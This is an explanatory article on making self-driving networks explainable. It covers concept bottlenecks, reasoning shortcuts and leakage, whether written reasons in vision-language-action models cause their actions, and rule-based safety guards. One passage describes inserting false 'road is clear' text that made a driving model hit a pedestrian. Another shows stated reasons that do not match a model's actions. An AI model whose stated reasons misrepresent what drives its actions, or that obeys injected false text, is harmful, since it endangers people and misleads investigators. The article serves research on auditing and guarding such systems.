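Without remedies, the rule about red lights and pedestrians allows 27 solutions. The table shows the effect of the main remedies, assuming that the training images include all four scenes.

| Remedy | Main cost | Solutions left | On BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label both concepts in every image | A great deal of human work | 1 | Better concepts, but shortcuts remain |
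| Let each concept see only its own object | Software has to locate the objects first | 1 | Not evaluated |
| Label a few examples of each concept | Little human work | 1, if images of different concepts are easy to separate | Better concepts, but shortcuts remain |
| Train on a second task with different rules | Correct actions for the second task | 4, if the task is driving the ambulance | Not evaluated |
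| Make the network redraw the image from its concepts | A second network | 6 | Not evaluated, and probably impractical |
| Push the network to use all concepts | Almost none | No guaranteed reduction | Better concepts, but shortcuts remain |

Labelling every image gives the strongest guarantee, but for BDD-OIA, with 16,028 training images and 21 concepts, that takes about 337,000 yes-or-no answers. The guarantee also requires labels for every combination of concepts. If people label only the images with a red light and no pedestrian, 9 solutions remain. If they also label those with a pedestrian and no red light, 3 remain, because when both are present the network can still output any combination that leads to a stop.

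Separating the objects requires no concept labels, but the network needs input showing which part of the image belongs to which object. In street scenes, this input usually comes from another detector, which makes its own mistakes.

**A second task** can work as well as labels. Suppose the network also has to learn when an ambulance in an emergency should stop, which depends only on pedestrians. Each correct action for the ambulance then shows whether there is a pedestrian, and the count falls to 4, the same as if people had labelled the pedestrians. In another test, with digits, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog got a concept score of 0 when trained on sums alone and 99.8 when trained on sums and products together. It is difficult, though, to find a second driving task that separates the right concepts.

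Adding a rule can have a similar effect. If the rules state that a light can't be red and green at once, a network that correctly reports a green light can no longer report the pedestrian beneath it as a red light. This works only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights and an expert notices which rule is missing.

**Redrawing the image** prevents the network from using one report for two different scenes, because the report wouldn't specify which scene to draw. The network can still swap two concepts, since it can draw a pedestrian whenever its concept "red light" is true. Redrawing a whole street from 21 yes-or-no answers is also unrealistic without much more information about where things are.

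Labelling a few examples is the easiest way to link each concept's name to its intended meaning. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), a network converts each concept's labelled examples into lists of numbers and averages them into a prototype. A new image gets the concept whose prototype is nearest. If its squared distance is 1 to the "red light" prototype and 3 to the "no red light" prototype, the probability of a red light is 88%. The rules still influence training, but through distances to prototypes built from examples that a person has labelled.

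On the digit task with 16 pairs, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The score rose much less on the driving task, from 0.08 to 0.16, with 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA (under 1% of the training set), though concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

The fall in collapse is convincing, but a concept score of 0.16 is still very poor, and its standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.15. The guarantee assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters, which is true of handwritten digits but may not be true of crowded streets. These scores also come from a different setup than the 2023 scores, as the much lower starting point shows, so they are not evidence that full labelling is four times as good.

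Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have evaluated on BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut. They recommend choosing remedies based on the harm a confusion could cause. Mistaking one kind of obstacle for another may not matter if the car has to stop for both, whereas confusing pedestrians with red lights could kill someone. It therefore makes sense to label pedestrians and lights first.

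### Concepts from vision-language models

Developers can also take concepts from a vision-language model, a network trained on huge numbers of images and texts. Such a model learned the word "pedestrian" before developers combined it with the driving rules, so it doesn't have to learn the meaning from the car's actions.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested this idea on three simple tasks: adding numbers, deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. They first trained models to answer directly from the image. The models learned to give correct answers without learning the rule. They did well on images with as many objects as in training but failed on images with more, although the rule was the same and the prompt stated it.

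The researchers then used the model only to recognise the digits, shapes and colours, and had a separate program apply the rule exactly. This version was consistently more accurate on images with more objects. Larger models got better at recognising the objects but not necessarily at applying the rules, which is a good reason to leave the rules to a program.

None of these tasks involves driving, and recognising a digit is much easier than recognising a pedestrian at night. Marconato and colleagues warn that large pretrained models can misidentify even basic concepts, so using them to label training images could add many errors. But these are ordinary recognition errors, and training does not reward a model for making them consistently. A model that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light will often make the car do the wrong thing in other situations too.

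## Whether the stated reason produces the action

A network can learn its concepts correctly without the concepts affecting how the car drives. Whether this can happen depends first on how the designer connects the concepts to the planner.

### Two ways to connect concepts to a planner

Driving networks often have several heads, which are small final networks that each turn the same internal numbers into a different kind of output. In a parallel design, one head names concepts and another produces the path. If an engineer deleted the concept head, the car would drive the same, so the named concepts can't have caused its decisions. Xu and colleagues' network predicts actions and reasons side by side in this way, so it could give "pedestrian" as the reason while its action head responded to the brake lights of the car in front.

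In a concept bottleneck, the planner receives only the concepts, so its final choice has to depend on the numbers labelled "pedestrian", "red light" and so on. Some designers add a bypass that carries unnamed numbers past the concepts, which means the concepts are no longer the only input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes bypasses as a direct route by which other information can influence the prediction.

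Peng (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, added concept bottleneck layers to a driving network that others had trained. Vision models supplied most of the concept labels by detecting objects in each frame, which made the list of concepts easy to change. The new version predicted the car's controls at least as accurately as the original, but this is weak evidence that the concepts explain the controls, because a number labelled "pedestrian" can also contain other information.

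### Two pedestrian scores

A bottleneck might have a single concept, "pedestrian" (the numbers in this example are invented). The network scores "pedestrian" at 0.81 in an image of a woman standing on the pavement looking at her phone, and at 0.89 in an image of her stepping off the kerb. She is equally easy to see in both. The planner computes 50 × pedestrian − 42.5 and stops the car if the result is above zero. The result is −2 for the first image, so the car drives on, and +2 for the second, so it stops.

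Both decisions are correct, and so are both concepts, since there is a pedestrian in each image and both scores are far above 0.5. The difference between the two scores encodes whether the woman is stepping into the road, which isn't on the list of concepts. A passenger who saw "pedestrian: 89%" would probably think, mistakenly, that the car stopped because it was slightly more certain there was a pedestrian.

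This is leakage. Here the leaked information is a good reason to stop, but the same small difference could just as well encode the brake lights of the car in front.

Training encourages leakage because it rewards correct decisions as well as correct concepts. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, scoring a real pedestrian at 0.81 instead of 0.89 adds only about 0.09 to the penalty. If half of all pedestrians require a stop, a planner that can't tell which ones do incurs an average penalty of at least 0.69 per decision, so the total penalty falls when the pedestrian score also encodes whether to stop.

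Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to training, which requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image.

An experiment with images of simple objects demonstrated this. The network had to name an object's shape from concepts that revealed little about it, yet an ordinary bottleneck still got 99.9% right. Penalising any information in the scores that the concepts didn't account for reduced accuracy to 24.9% under the strongest penalty. Most of the original success must have come from information that the concept names didn't describe. The penalty reduced accuracy much less where the concepts were relevant to the task, from 77.6% to 73.5% on bird species and from 91.1%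 to 88.7% on other animals.

### Detecting leakage

One way to measure leakage is to ask how much the score reveals about the decision once the yes-or-no concept is known. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) writes this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is uncertainty in bits, y the decision, c the yes-or-no concept and ĉ the score. If half of all pedestrians require a stop, knowing only that there is a pedestrian leaves the decision as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. Knowing the score removes the uncertainty, so the leakage among these scenes is one bit.

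*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage by comparing accuracy. A planner that received only the true concept could get at most half of the pedestrian scenes right. The planner in the example gets all of them right, so its leakage is 50 percentage points.

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, where the score for a concept carries information about more than that concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a task with the same structure as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". When training put little weight on the concepts, the score for the first concept strongly predicted the second concept and the correct answer. With more weight on the concepts, some leakage remained, although concept accuracy was practically the same as in a network without leakage.

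Another test is to retrain the network after giving each training image the concept labels of some other image. The labels then contain no information about the image, so a network that still decides accurately must be getting its information some other way, which is called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in its own model but strong leakage in LF-CBM, an alternative that bases its decision on continuous scores.

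A low leakage score means little unless the model uses its concepts to make the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage about the correct answer of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM scores lower because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A head that predicts concepts in parallel with the decision could also score well without explaining the decision.

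### Hard concept values

The most direct remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Both 0.81 and 0.89 then become "yes", and the planner can no longer use the difference between them to detect whether the woman is stepping into the road. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the correct answer. The network was still highly accurate with continuous scores, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing, when it received only "yes" or "no".

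Hard values rule out leakage only if the network learns its concepts separately from the decisions. If it learns both together, "pedestrian" can still come to mean "any reason to stop". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that separate training reduces performance because the two parts can't adapt to each other.

In the example, the car must now either stop for every pedestrian on the pavement or drive on when one steps out. The best solution is to add "stepping into the road" as a concept, but designers can't think of everything that matters in traffic. Hard values also discard genuine uncertainty, as any threshold does.

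A team at MIT extracts concepts that a network has already learned and limits each prediction to five of them, partly to keep out unwanted information. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, lead researcher Antonio De Santis acknowledges that black-box models are still more accurate.

A fixed rule makes leakage easier to notice. Suppose the rule is "stop if the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.5". Both scores would stop the car. To make it drive past the woman on the pavement, training would have to push her score below 0.5, and the display would wrongly show no pedestrian. The extra information would still affect the decision, but anyone who compared the display with the road could see the mistake.

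### Changing a concept to see what happens

An intervention tests the bottleneck by changing a concept and checking whether the decision changes as it should. In a network with leakage, even correcting a wrong concept value can make the decision worse.

Part of the difficulty is choosing a number that means "yes". A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite value inside the network, so, as Almudévar and colleagues explain, developers usually use the 95th percentile of the values in the training data. In the example, this would be about 0.89 if enough of the training images show someone stepping out. If the network misses a woman standing on the pavement and an engineer sets "pedestrian" to that value, this also activates the hidden message that she is stepping into the road, and the car stops unnecessarily.

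Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both had perfect scores on the usual measures of concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one network did as well as a planner trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. A drop like this is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out.

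Interventions also require someone to supply the true concepts, and testing combinations of concepts takes many runs. Changing the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA one at a time takes 21 runs per scene, but trying every combination would take more than two million.

### Training concepts to cause the decision

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to build the causal link into the network. Their design, CCW-Net, converts an existing network's internal numbers into one vector (a list of numbers) per concept. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how it appears in this scene. A final stage computes the output from these vectors alone, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing.

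Training can then add penalties for breaking three criteria:

- **Necessity:** absent concepts should have no effect. Training replaces an absent concept with an artificial "present" version and penalises any change in the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the correct output when their separate contributions are added together.
- **Independence:** the effect of all the concepts together should equal the sum of their separate effects.

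These criteria fit some decisions better than others. Under the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", the car stops fully for either one or for both. If a full stop counts as 1, the separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 1, so a good rule breaks both sufficiency and independence. The necessity penalty is also odd for a car, because the car should brake if someone switches on "pedestrian" to correct a missed detection, but this training discourages it from reacting.

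To evaluate the result, Rountree and colleagues mix concept vectors from similar scenes with different labels, run the final stage on the mixtures, and record how much each concept changes the output. A concept's share is its effect divided by the sum of the effects of all concepts. If "red light" is present and changes the braking by 0.9, while "cyclist" is absent and changes it by 0.1, then 90% of the effect comes from active (present) concepts.

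| Test | Comparison model | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | CCW-Net with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control, 4 concepts | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Racing game, 3 concepts | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Bird images, 112 concepts | 41.6% | 91.3% | Not tested |

The comparison model is a concept bottleneck in the bird test and an earlier design, CW-Net, in the other two. CW-Net's shares match an even spread of the effect over all the concepts, although it predicted its concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net. On birds, concept accuracy was 99.6% for CCW-Net and 97.7% for the bottleneck, so the large difference in effect shares comes mainly from the architecture. However, the bird test used a different measure, setting each concept to "absent" in turn, which has little effect in CCW-Net if the concept is already absent.

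Only the racing game involved driving. Its three concepts, "left", "right" and "straight", describe what the car is doing but not why, so even a perfect score would explain little. The causal penalties also made little difference in this game, since 87.5% and 89.8% are within each other's margins of error. On left turns, "left" accounted for 74.5% of the effect and "straight" for most of the rest. CCW-Net copied the original driver less accurately than CW-Net, with a mean squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015, though both finished the track.

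The measure is still useful because it detects faults that concept accuracy misses. In separate tests, mislabelling 10% of the training data reduced the active share from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the game, while concept accuracy barely changed. But a high share doesn't rule out leakage. In the case of the woman at the kerb, all the effect passes through "pedestrian", which is present in both images, so the active share would be 100%. The measure also counts any effect of an absent concept as a fault, although the absence of pedestrians is often a good reason to drive on.

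### Reasons written as text

Many newer driving networks output reasons in sentences. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, generates text such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and produces a path. The path may not depend on the text, even when the text is fluent and correct.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* tries to solve this by training a network on the recorded decisions of three rule-based planners driving through simulated scenes. The first follows the car ahead at a safe distance, the second can also change lanes, and the third generates several paths, checks them for safety and picks the best.

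The developers turn each record into a four-part text covering the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. For each type of scene, they use the planner that drove best. A language model with four billion parameters then learns to write the text followed by the path.

| Training text | Error over 3 seconds, 3 cameras | Missed paths, 3 cameras | Error over 3 seconds, 8 cameras | Missed paths, 8 cameras |
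|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| What the planner decided | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Also how it eliminated the alternatives | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The error is the average distance from the rule-based planner's path, and a path counts as missed if it deviates too far. Most of the gain comes from the short version of the text. All the tests took place in simulation, and no car ever followed the predicted paths.

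The developers argue that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction". This is true of the training examples, because the same calculation produced the recorded reasons and the path. For example, if the recorded reason for rejecting a lane change is a cyclist, the rule-based planner did reject it because of the cyclist.

The stated reason may not produce the action in the trained network, which also has the camera images, the car's recent motion and the route when it produces a path. The network could learn to write "cyclist in the next lane" from the images and separately learn to keep the car in its lane from the same images, and training would not favor a network that connected the two. Testing whether the path depends on the text requires changing the text, but the published comparisons vary only the training.

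Some evidence from other models suggests that training on reasons isn't enough to make a model rely on them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) taught a model to write reasons, then trained a planner on those reasons. The planner did well, but its performance dropped drastically when the researchers removed other information it received as text. The written reasons were still available, so the planner can't have relied mainly on them.

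### Editing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons generated by four driving models while leaving the images unchanged. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless symbols, or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They also reworded each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording on the model's path from the effect of the edits. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

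| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Changing the decision in ORION's stated reason altered its path no more than rewording the reason did. AutoVLA's path changed more when the reason was missing than when it was wrong. Only Alpamayo-1.5's path changed clearly under all three kinds of edit that altered the reason's meaning, and even the largest of these changes was about a fifth of the change when the camera images were blank.

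That last comparison is rather harsh, because blinding a car is a drastic change, while "nudge left" may require moving the path by only 0.64 metres. But Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited paths went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was first heading.

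The researchers also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text responds to what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change when the reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

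A reason can also agree with the action without causing it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's stated intentions about speed matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. They then took one of ORION's own texts that made the car slow down and used it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the predicted distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times by 0.85 metres. The text's effect on the path didn't depend on its meaning. ORION's reasons and actions probably agreed because both responded to the same images.

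Alpamayo-1.5's text and actions matched less often. As it approached a stopped car in its lane, they matched only 13% of the time at medium distance, partly because it had already slowed while the text still called for braking. But the text did influence its speed. On an empty road, a sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance it covered in about six seconds by 20 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened the predicted path slightly.

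That influence can be dangerous. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text saying the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb, Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials. Without the false text, it had always stopped. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. With a stopped car in the lane, the false text had no effect. Alpamayo had learned from real roads, and the unfamiliar simulator probably made it rely on the text more than usual.

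If the written reason controls the car, a false reason can cause a crash. If it doesn't, the car is safer from such errors, but its reasons are of little use to an investigator.

### Training the path to follow the decision

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) point out in *Commit2Drive* that ordinary training lets a planner ignore a stated decision if the scene alone is enough to predict the correct path. They therefore train it on the same scene with several decisions, each paired with a different path. In a scene where both slowing down and keeping speed are safe, the planner has to produce a slowing path for one decision and a steady path for the other. Because the images are identical, it can only get both paths right by using the decision.

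The four decisions are stop, slow, keep speed and accelerate, and each comes with a target, such as the speed to reach. Under a fixed rule, a path counts as "stop" if it ends below 0.5 metres per second, as "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as "keep" otherwise. Training penalises the network if its path doesn't match the decision. On the road, nothing blocks a path that doesn't match, so the agreement is learned but not guaranteed.

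Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated decision in only 1.8% of frames on ten simulated routes. For MindDrive, the model on which Commit2Drive builds, the figure was 83.5% in simulated driving. In one scene, MindDrive's stated decision was repeatedly to maintain a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated, and the car then hit a pedestrian.

Agreement alone could have the same explanation as in ORION, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's decision with a different one. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This result is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a well-written training trace. When the researchers trained the planner only on the expert driver's decision in each scene, the share of contradictions rose from 2% to 25%.

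The car's actual movement differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the system keeps replanning and carries out only the beginning of each plan. "Slowing down" could accurately describe the current plan and still be wrong about what the car does over the next three seconds. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.9% of 220 test routes, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive on the same computer.

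The decisions also cover only speed, and the forced-decision test doesn't explain why the language model chose a particular decision. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian", the test shows that "slow down" controls the planned path, but not that the pedestrian led to "slow down". Showing that would require another intervention, such as removing the pedestrian from the facts the model receives.

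A written rule can connect the stated reason to the action. Commit2Drive's planner accepts decisions from any source, so Zhang and colleagues could add one rule for red lights and one for imminent collisions without retraining it. When the red-light rule issues "stop", a reader knows which reported fact led to the decision, and the planner has learned to follow such decisions. On ten routes, the driving score was 53.1 out of 100 without the two rules and 51.6 with them.

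## Rules that overrule a learned planner

Commit2Drive's two added rules choose a decision before the planner produces a path. Designers can also put rules after a learned planner to check its proposals. If a proposal fails the check, the software changes it or brakes; otherwise, the car carries it out. According to the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Embedding Human-Understandable Symbolic Rules into Vision-Language Decision Systems*, a network that is trained with the rules but not checked against them while driving may still occasionally do something dangerous.

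### Propose, check, replace

Researchers call such a check a shield. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which removes forbidden options before the planner chooses, from a post-shield, which keeps or replaces the option the planner has chosen.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a post-shield to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving network. The network outputs one number for steering and one for speed, from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). Five rules then limit these numbers. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at high speed.

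For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, √(2 × braking × distance). With 18 metres left and braking of 4 m/s², that speed is 12 m/s. A car travelling at 15 m/s is 3 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a fixed number, say 10, and makes the result negative, which gives an upper limit of −0.3 (the numbers are invented). If the network outputs 0.4, the guard replaces it with −0.3, the nearest permitted value, and does not change the steering.

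Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but like any check on a learned planner, it doesn't explain the planner's proposal. The network may have failed to detect the light, or it may have detected the light and followed the car ahead anyway. An engineer would fix these two faults differently.

If the network outputs a braking command of −0.5, the guard leaves it unchanged, and the trace shows only that no rule blocked it. Commands of −0.4 or −0.8 would have passed too. If a rule layer computed the whole decision, its trace would at least show how the input facts led to one of these values rather than another.

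### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident, since no car can be guaranteed never to be in one.

Its simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car accelerates until it responds, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

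d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- **d**: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- **v** and **w**: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- **ρ**: the rear car's response time
- **a**: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- **b**: the least it must brake afterwards
- **B**: the hardest braking expected of the front car

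Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vρ + ½aρ² | Distance the rear car covers before braking | 10.25 m |
| (v + aρ)² / (2b) | Distance it then needs to stop from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| w² / (2B) | Distance the front car needs to stop | 25.0 m |
| d | First two distances minus the third | 40.4 m |

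Once the gap is smaller than this, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, assuming the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than B. A collision can't happen before the gap becomes unsafe, and a car that responds correctly from that moment has room to stop.

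The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 22 metres is enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because overly cautious ones would hold up traffic. A trace that records only "unsafe distance" would not show which values were used.

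When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and applies the lowest. The trace can therefore show which vehicle made the car brake.

Suppose the perception system measures a gap of 45 metres when the real gap is 35. The trace shows "45 is more than 40.4, so the gap is safe". This reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false because the car is 5.4 metres too close. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car behaves as assumed in the formula, they collide at about 24 km/h.

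The proof about following distance does not cover sensing errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address these separately, proposing that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object.

A check may also make the same mistakes as the planner. The TransFuser guard takes its object detections from TransFuser, although it also uses radar to find solid objects of any kind. In one simulated scene, the network accelerated towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard intervened because its radar detected the wall. Waymo describes a learned model that produces both paths and the signals used to validate them, so an error in the model could affect a path and its validation.

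But a completely separate check can be too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer made far fewer emergency stops when it could use lane information from the learned layer. It could then place falsely detected obstacles outside the car's lane, and it often eased off the throttle instead of braking hard. This makes driving smoother, but anyone reading the trace must also verify the learned layer's lane information.

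### Patronus

Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, combined a hand-written planner with Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, and gave the planner final authority. The November 2026 version runs 20 times a second:

1. The planner lists up to six options: keep lane, nudge left or right, change lane left or right, and emergency stop.
2. It blocks every option that would pass too close to an object, except the emergency stop, which is always available.
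3. Alpamayo recommends an option in text. It runs in the background, so the planner uses its most recent answer.
4. The planner carries out the option, but never faster than its own target speed.
5. If a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away or a pedestrian is close ahead, full braking overrides everything else.

The design lets Alpamayo request certain emergency manoeuvres that are not on the list, but the planner must first detect physical evidence for them. For example, the planner should allow a burst of acceleration only if something within 30 metres behind the car is approaching faster than 5 m/s. If the car is stuck, Alpamayo can generate an escape sequence, such as moving left and creeping forward, which the planner carries out at 1.5 m/s with emergency braking still active.

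Pal tested the system in 36 episodes in the CARLA driving simulator, about 33 minutes of driving in one town in clear weather. The planner received exact positions from the simulator, even for pedestrians hidden behind trucks, so the tests did not cover perception errors. Pal has not yet run the planner without Alpamayo for comparison, so it is unclear whether the model improved the driving.

The car kept its lane in 91% of the 39,207 time steps. It reached a deadlock eight times. In three of these, Alpamayo produced an escape sequence and the planner executed it. In the other five, the car kept waiting for a usable plan. It spent 23% of all time steps waiting for one.

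Pal's audit traced many of the problems to the connection between the two components:

- **Old answers.** Alpamayo typically took 11 seconds to answer. The simulation ran at about half speed, so this was roughly 5 seconds of simulated time, in which a car at the cruising speed of 8.3 m/s travels over 40 metres. Nothing checked whether an answer was out of date.
- **Missing options.** The software cut every prompt to 1,200 characters. The list of options came last, so Alpamayo sometimes may not have received it.
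- **Unrecognised answers.** The software looked for exact keywords. It recognised "NUDGE_RIGHT" but not "Nudge to the right", and used a default option instead.
- **An unused check.** The software converted requests to brake or swerve into ordinary options before they reached the check for physical evidence. That check never received a single emergency request.
- **Lost escape plans.** The software could discard a request for an escape plan before Alpamayo started on it, or accept an answer written before the request. There was no time limit on waiting.

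The audit is more informative here than a driving score would be. One of Alpamayo's answers was "Nudge to the right to clear the green road obstacle". The software doesn't recognise this wording, so it would use its default, keeping the lane. If an obstacle blocks the lane, the default becomes the next available option, a nudge to the right. The car would then make the recommended move, even though the sentence had no effect. Someone comparing the text with the car's movement would wrongly conclude that Alpamayo had made the decision.

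### Recording which component decided

In one test with a cyclist, a backup system stopped the car. A log has to show whether the backup system or the planner caused a stop like that, and a record of the braking alone can't. For each decision, the log must record at least the following.

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The learned planner's proposal before any change | What would the planner have done? |
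| The facts the check used, and when the sensors recorded them | Were the facts true and up to date? |
| Each rule's result, with the measured value and the limit | Why did the proposal pass or fail? |
| The source of the final command: proposal, correction, default or emergency braking | Which component decided? |
| The command sent to the steering and brakes, and the car's movement | Did the car carry out the decision? |

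For the red light, the entry might read "proposal 0.4; red-light limit −0.3 at 18 m and 15 m/s; command −0.3; source: red-light rule". Without the proposal value, a reader couldn't tell whether the network had already proposed braking for the light or the guard had overridden it.

At every time step, Patronus records the scene, the options, the selection, Alpamayo's text, its delay, the result of the evidence check and the controls. Pal's list of recorded data doesn't include whether the selection was Alpamayo's or the default, but an investigator could find out by running the stored text through the keyword search again. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of a safety filter for cruise control, the early records left out why the filter fell back on its emergency action.

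Even a complete log can't record what would have happened without the override. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that checking whether the car needed to brake means reconstructing that outcome from data logged before the intervention. The planner's original proposal is essential for this because it gives the path a simulator has to continue.

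Production cars need such records too. NVIDIA, which makes Alpamayo, supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with driver-assistance software that runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. NVIDIA's chief executive says in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* that an evaluator switches to the simpler system when confidence is low. The car's log would need to include the confidence value, the threshold and which system was in control. These would show that low confidence caused the switch, but not what made the situation difficult.

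The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must store safety-relevant data for oversight. That data should include the planner's proposals that the backup system rejects, because a planner needs attention if only the backup system keeps the car from crashing.

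### Many fewer crashes, a few more reasons

There is strong evidence that overrides improve safety, at least in simulation. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their guard three times on each of 100 short routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

| Share of routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
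| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard can restrict a command but can't find a better route. In one scene, the network steered into the oncoming lane and the guard could only stop the car, which then ran out of time. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

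In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used hand-written rules about speed, position and time to raise the number of successful parking attempts from 327 to 375 out of 384. They designed the rules for failures they had already observed in the same simulated car park, and the rules used exact coordinates, so a real car would probably gain less.

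*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both safety and explanation. The system takes one path from a learned planner and one from a rule-based planner, and rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. In 1,118 simulated scenarios, this check reduced collisions that were the car's fault from 40 to 16.

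Every rejection comes with a reason and the name of the planner responsible, but the check rejected at least one path in only 0.70% of time steps, and both paths in 0.12%. In the other 99.3% of time steps, the only explanation it gives is that both paths passed.

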